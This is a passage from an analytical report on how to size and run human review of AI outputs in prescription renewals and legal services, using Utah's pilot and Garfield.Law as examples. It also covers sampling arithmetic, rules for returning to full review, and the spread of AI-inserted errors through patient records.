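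An average error rate also doesn't show how serious the errors are. Wrongly renewing folic acid would rarely hurt anyone, but wrongly renewing apixaban could cause a fatal bleed. In its memorandum, the office proposed that the AI ask about signs of bleeding, interacting drugs and recent or planned procedures before every refill of a blood thinner. The first supply would last only 30 days, and a physician would check the patient's kidney function and continuing need for the drug after about 90 days. The office also proposed removing flecainide, a drug for irregular heartbeat, and has since done so. These measures do more to prevent catastrophic errors than lowering the average error rate would.

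Whether harm can be undone depends on how soon someone finds the error. A physician who reviews a renewal the same day may be able to stop it at the pharmacy. If the error is found in a monthly sample, the patient may have taken the drug for weeks. Some harms never appear as errors. *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals*, a commentary from March 2026, points out that physicians use expiring prescriptions to bring patients in for other checks, so it counts the lost visit as a risk even when every renewal is correct.

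The main argument against physician review is that delay harms patients too. The memorandum cites an estimate that failure to take prescribed medication is associated with about 125,000 deaths a year in the United States. That supports offering a quick renewal service more than it supports removing the physician from it. Patients already get the service with review, so removing review saves only the wait for approval. If that wait is a few hours and the patient still has tablets left, it does little harm.

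A company that doesn't pay for the harm also has less reason to review. Doctronic's terms of service denied liability for malpractice and capped damages at the greater of $200 or six months of fees. With the costs in the first example, a company that stood to lose only $200 per error would save money by dropping review whenever p was below about 5%. For a patient facing $50,000 of harm, the threshold is 0.22%. The memorandum proposed removing the malpractice clause and lifting the cap for renewals in the pilot.

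### Where the pilot stands

*Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* (Perrone, July 2026) reported that Doctronic expected to move soon to fully automated refills. Seven months into the pilot, physicians were still reviewing every renewal, according to Fierce Healthcare. By then, the state and the medical board had set up a joint working group.

The agreement's first term ran until October 2026. The office must decide on any extension, and its FAQ does not report that any medication group has advanced to review after release. By 9 October, the wider programme had nevertheless grown to include pilots by Legion, Nolla and August AI, and two health systems, Intermountain and University of Utah Health, had signed on (Bruce, 2026, *Utah's AI physician experiment expands*).

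To its credit, Utah has cautiously kept full review for longer than the original 250 patients might have required. The pilot has so far tested the AI only with physicians checking its work, so it can't yet show how safe the AI is without those checks.

### An English law firm that limits the task

Garfield.Law uses AI to help businesses recover unpaid debts of up to £10,000. The Solicitors Regulation Authority authorised it in 2025 as the first purely AI-based law firm in England and Wales. The system can't propose case law, which the regulator considers a high-risk area for hallucinations, and it needs the client's approval for every step. Named solicitors remain responsible for everything it produces.

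The ban on case law prevents the kind of error that has caused most of the trouble in court filings, so nobody has to catch it. Preventing errors this way is often cheaper than reviewing for them. Debt claims also suit the approach because they follow fixed procedural rules and usually depend on a few facts, such as the invoice amount and whether the customer has paid.

The client's approval is a useful check on those facts, because the client probably knows better than a solicitor whether the invoice was paid. But most clients can't tell whether a claim is out of time or a court form is complete, so their approval can't replace a lawyer's check of the legal steps.

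Legal Futures' *SRA authorises first AI-only law firm* reports that Philip Young, the founder of Garfield, was checking every document himself at launch. He planned to move to "risk-based sampling" once he was confident in the results. Garfield's prices explain the plan. The firm charged £7.50 for a letter demanding payment before legal action, so if a solicitor's time costs £150 an hour, three minutes of checking would use up the whole fee.

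Neither the regulator nor Young named an error rate at which sampling could begin. Garfield does not appear to have since published its error rate or announced that it now samples. The case is therefore a good example of how to restrict a task, but it provides no evidence on whether sampling is safe.

A firm in Garfield's position could decide how much to review each step by how hard it is to undo. A mistaken polite reminder about an invoice does little damage, because the customer can reply that they have paid. A mistaken request for a default judgment is more dangerous, because the court may rule against someone who never responded. The firm could review a sample of the reminders and have a solicitor review every request for judgment.

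### Set the size of the sample

Suppose a service releases 5,000 outputs a month and 5 of them contain a consequential error. The chance that a random 10% sample includes at least one of the five is

1 − 0.90⁵ = 41%

If reviewers catch half of the errors they see, each error has only a 5% chance of being found, and the chance of finding at least one falls to

1 − 0.95⁵ = 23%

On average, a reviewer would find the first error after about four months, and it would be the twentieth the service had released. A month with no errors in the sample is therefore weak evidence that the service released none.

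To choose a sample size, the organisation first decides which error rate it would be unwilling to miss. For a 95% chance of finding at least one error at that rate, it needs about

3 ÷ (error rate × catch rate)

reviews. For an error rate of 1% and a catch rate of 50%, that is 3 ÷ 0.005 = 600 reviews. The number depends very little on how many outputs the service releases. Six hundred reviews are 12% of 5,000 outputs and 1.2% of 50,000, and a service with only 500 outputs a month can't reach that number even by reviewing everything.

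Reviewing a fixed percentage of outputs, such as Utah's 5–10%, gives small services too little information. If a service renewed 500 prescriptions a month and 1% were wrong, a 10% sample would have a 39% chance of including at least one error, and a 5% sample a 22% chance. A small service should either keep reviewing every output or combine its sample results over several months, which would mean noticing problems later.

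Careful reviews of fewer outputs can be as informative as quick reviews of many. Six hundred five-minute reviews take 50 hours. If eight minutes were enough to search the record and raised the catch rate to 80%, the service could learn as much from 375 reviews, which would also take 50 hours.

Software should pick the sample at random, so that staff can't avoid difficult cases. The service can review a larger share of dangerous outputs, or all of them, as long as it reports each group separately and weights each group's results by its share of all outputs. Complaints and reports from pharmacists are useful, but they can't replace the random sample, because many people who receive a wrong answer never find out.

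### Decide in advance when to restore full review

An organisation that has saved money by sampling will be tempted to explain away bad results. It should therefore write down beforehand what would make it return to full review. Suppose the service considers an error rate of 0.5% acceptable and 2% unacceptable. With 600 reviews a month and a catch rate of 50%, it would find an average of 1.5 errors a month at the acceptable rate and 6 at the unacceptable one. Possible rules perform as follows:

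| Restore full review after finding | Chance of a false alarm in a month at 0.5% | Chance of noticing in the first month at 2% |
|---|---|---|
| 3 or more errors | 19% | 94% |
| 4 or more errors | 7% | 85% |
| 5 or more errors | 2% | 72% |

With a limit of four, the service would return to full review unnecessarily about once every 15 months, and would miss a fourfold rise in errors about one month in seven. A clinic that handles dangerous drugs might prefer a limit of three and accept more false alarms.

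The rule works only if the catch rate stays the same. If reviewers grow careless and catch 25% of errors instead of 50%, the service will estimate a 2% error rate as 1%, so it should keep planting known errors in the sample to measure the catch rate.

One serious event should be enough to restore full review, whatever the monthly count. Utah's newer pilots must report a severe adverse event, a critical system failure or a data breach to the state within 24 hours, and physicians then go back to reviewing every output. The service also needs enough reviewers to do this. If it dismissed them when it began sampling, it can only shut down or keep releasing unreviewed outputs after a serious event. A clinic can solve this by keeping a manual process ready and limiting the requests it accepts until reviewers are available.

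Full review should continue until the organisation has found the cause, fixed it and collected enough new results to justify sampling again. Results from before the fix should not count towards this, because the fix changed the system.

### Test again after every change

The same applies to planned changes. In a commentary described by TechTarget, Michelle Mello, a Stanford professor of health policy and law, warns that a company may change a tool substantially after approval without the same scrutiny. Adding drugs to the permitted list is such a change, as is a new model or prompt.

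A safe order is to test the new version on the question bank, then run it on live requests without releasing its drafts, and then review all its outputs before sampling resumes. If reviewers catch half of the errors, they must find none in 600 outputs during that last stage to rule out an error rate of 1%. A service with 5,000 outputs a month produces 600 in four days. One with 200 a month needs three months, so it should combine small changes into one or two releases a year.

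Some changes come without notice, such as when a supplier updates a model but keeps its name. Running a few dozen fixed questions every day can reveal a sudden change in the answers. That is too few questions to estimate p, but a clear change is a reason to run the whole bank.

### Errors that stay in the patient's record

Even if the model stays the same, the records it reads will contain more AI-written text over time. An error that a reviewer approves in one note can then reappear in later drafts. *AI in the Clinical Documentation Loop* (Liu, Nguyen and Gurgenci, November 2026) tested how often this happens, using the records of 300 hospital admissions from before language models were in use.

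The researchers had one model rewrite a passage in a patient's notes, then add a possible diagnosis that the record didn't support. A second model read all the notes and summarised the hospital stay. Because of the added text, the false diagnosis appeared in 24.6% of the summaries when it was a condition that often accompanies the patient's main illness, and in 16.1% when it was unrelated. The summaries nearly always called the diagnosis possible rather than confirmed. For five other models, the rates ranged from 2.5% to 31.2%. Standard measures of summary quality did not reveal the problem.

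One of the researchers, a clinician, examined 24 pairs of summaries and judged only 14 of the added diagnoses to be unsupported. Seven of the 14 reappeared, and the clinician thought five of those would probably lead to unnecessary tests or a change in treatment.

The researchers inserted these errors on purpose, and no reviewer had approved them, so the rates don't show how often approved errors spread in a real hospital. They also tested only openly available models, and others may behave differently. There is still reason to set H higher for visit notes than for messages that nobody will read again, because one missed error in a note can affect several later decisions.

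It also makes the error harder to find. If an automated checker or a human reviewer compares a new draft with the record, they will find the false diagnosis there and mark the statement as supported. The record system should therefore label AI-drafted passages and link each diagnosis to the test or examination behind it.

When a sampled review finds an error in a note, someone has to correct that note, find and correct the same error in later notes, letters and summaries, and tell the clinicians who may have acted on it. The question bank should also include records with AI-written notes, some containing known errors, so that the next test shows whether the model repeats them.
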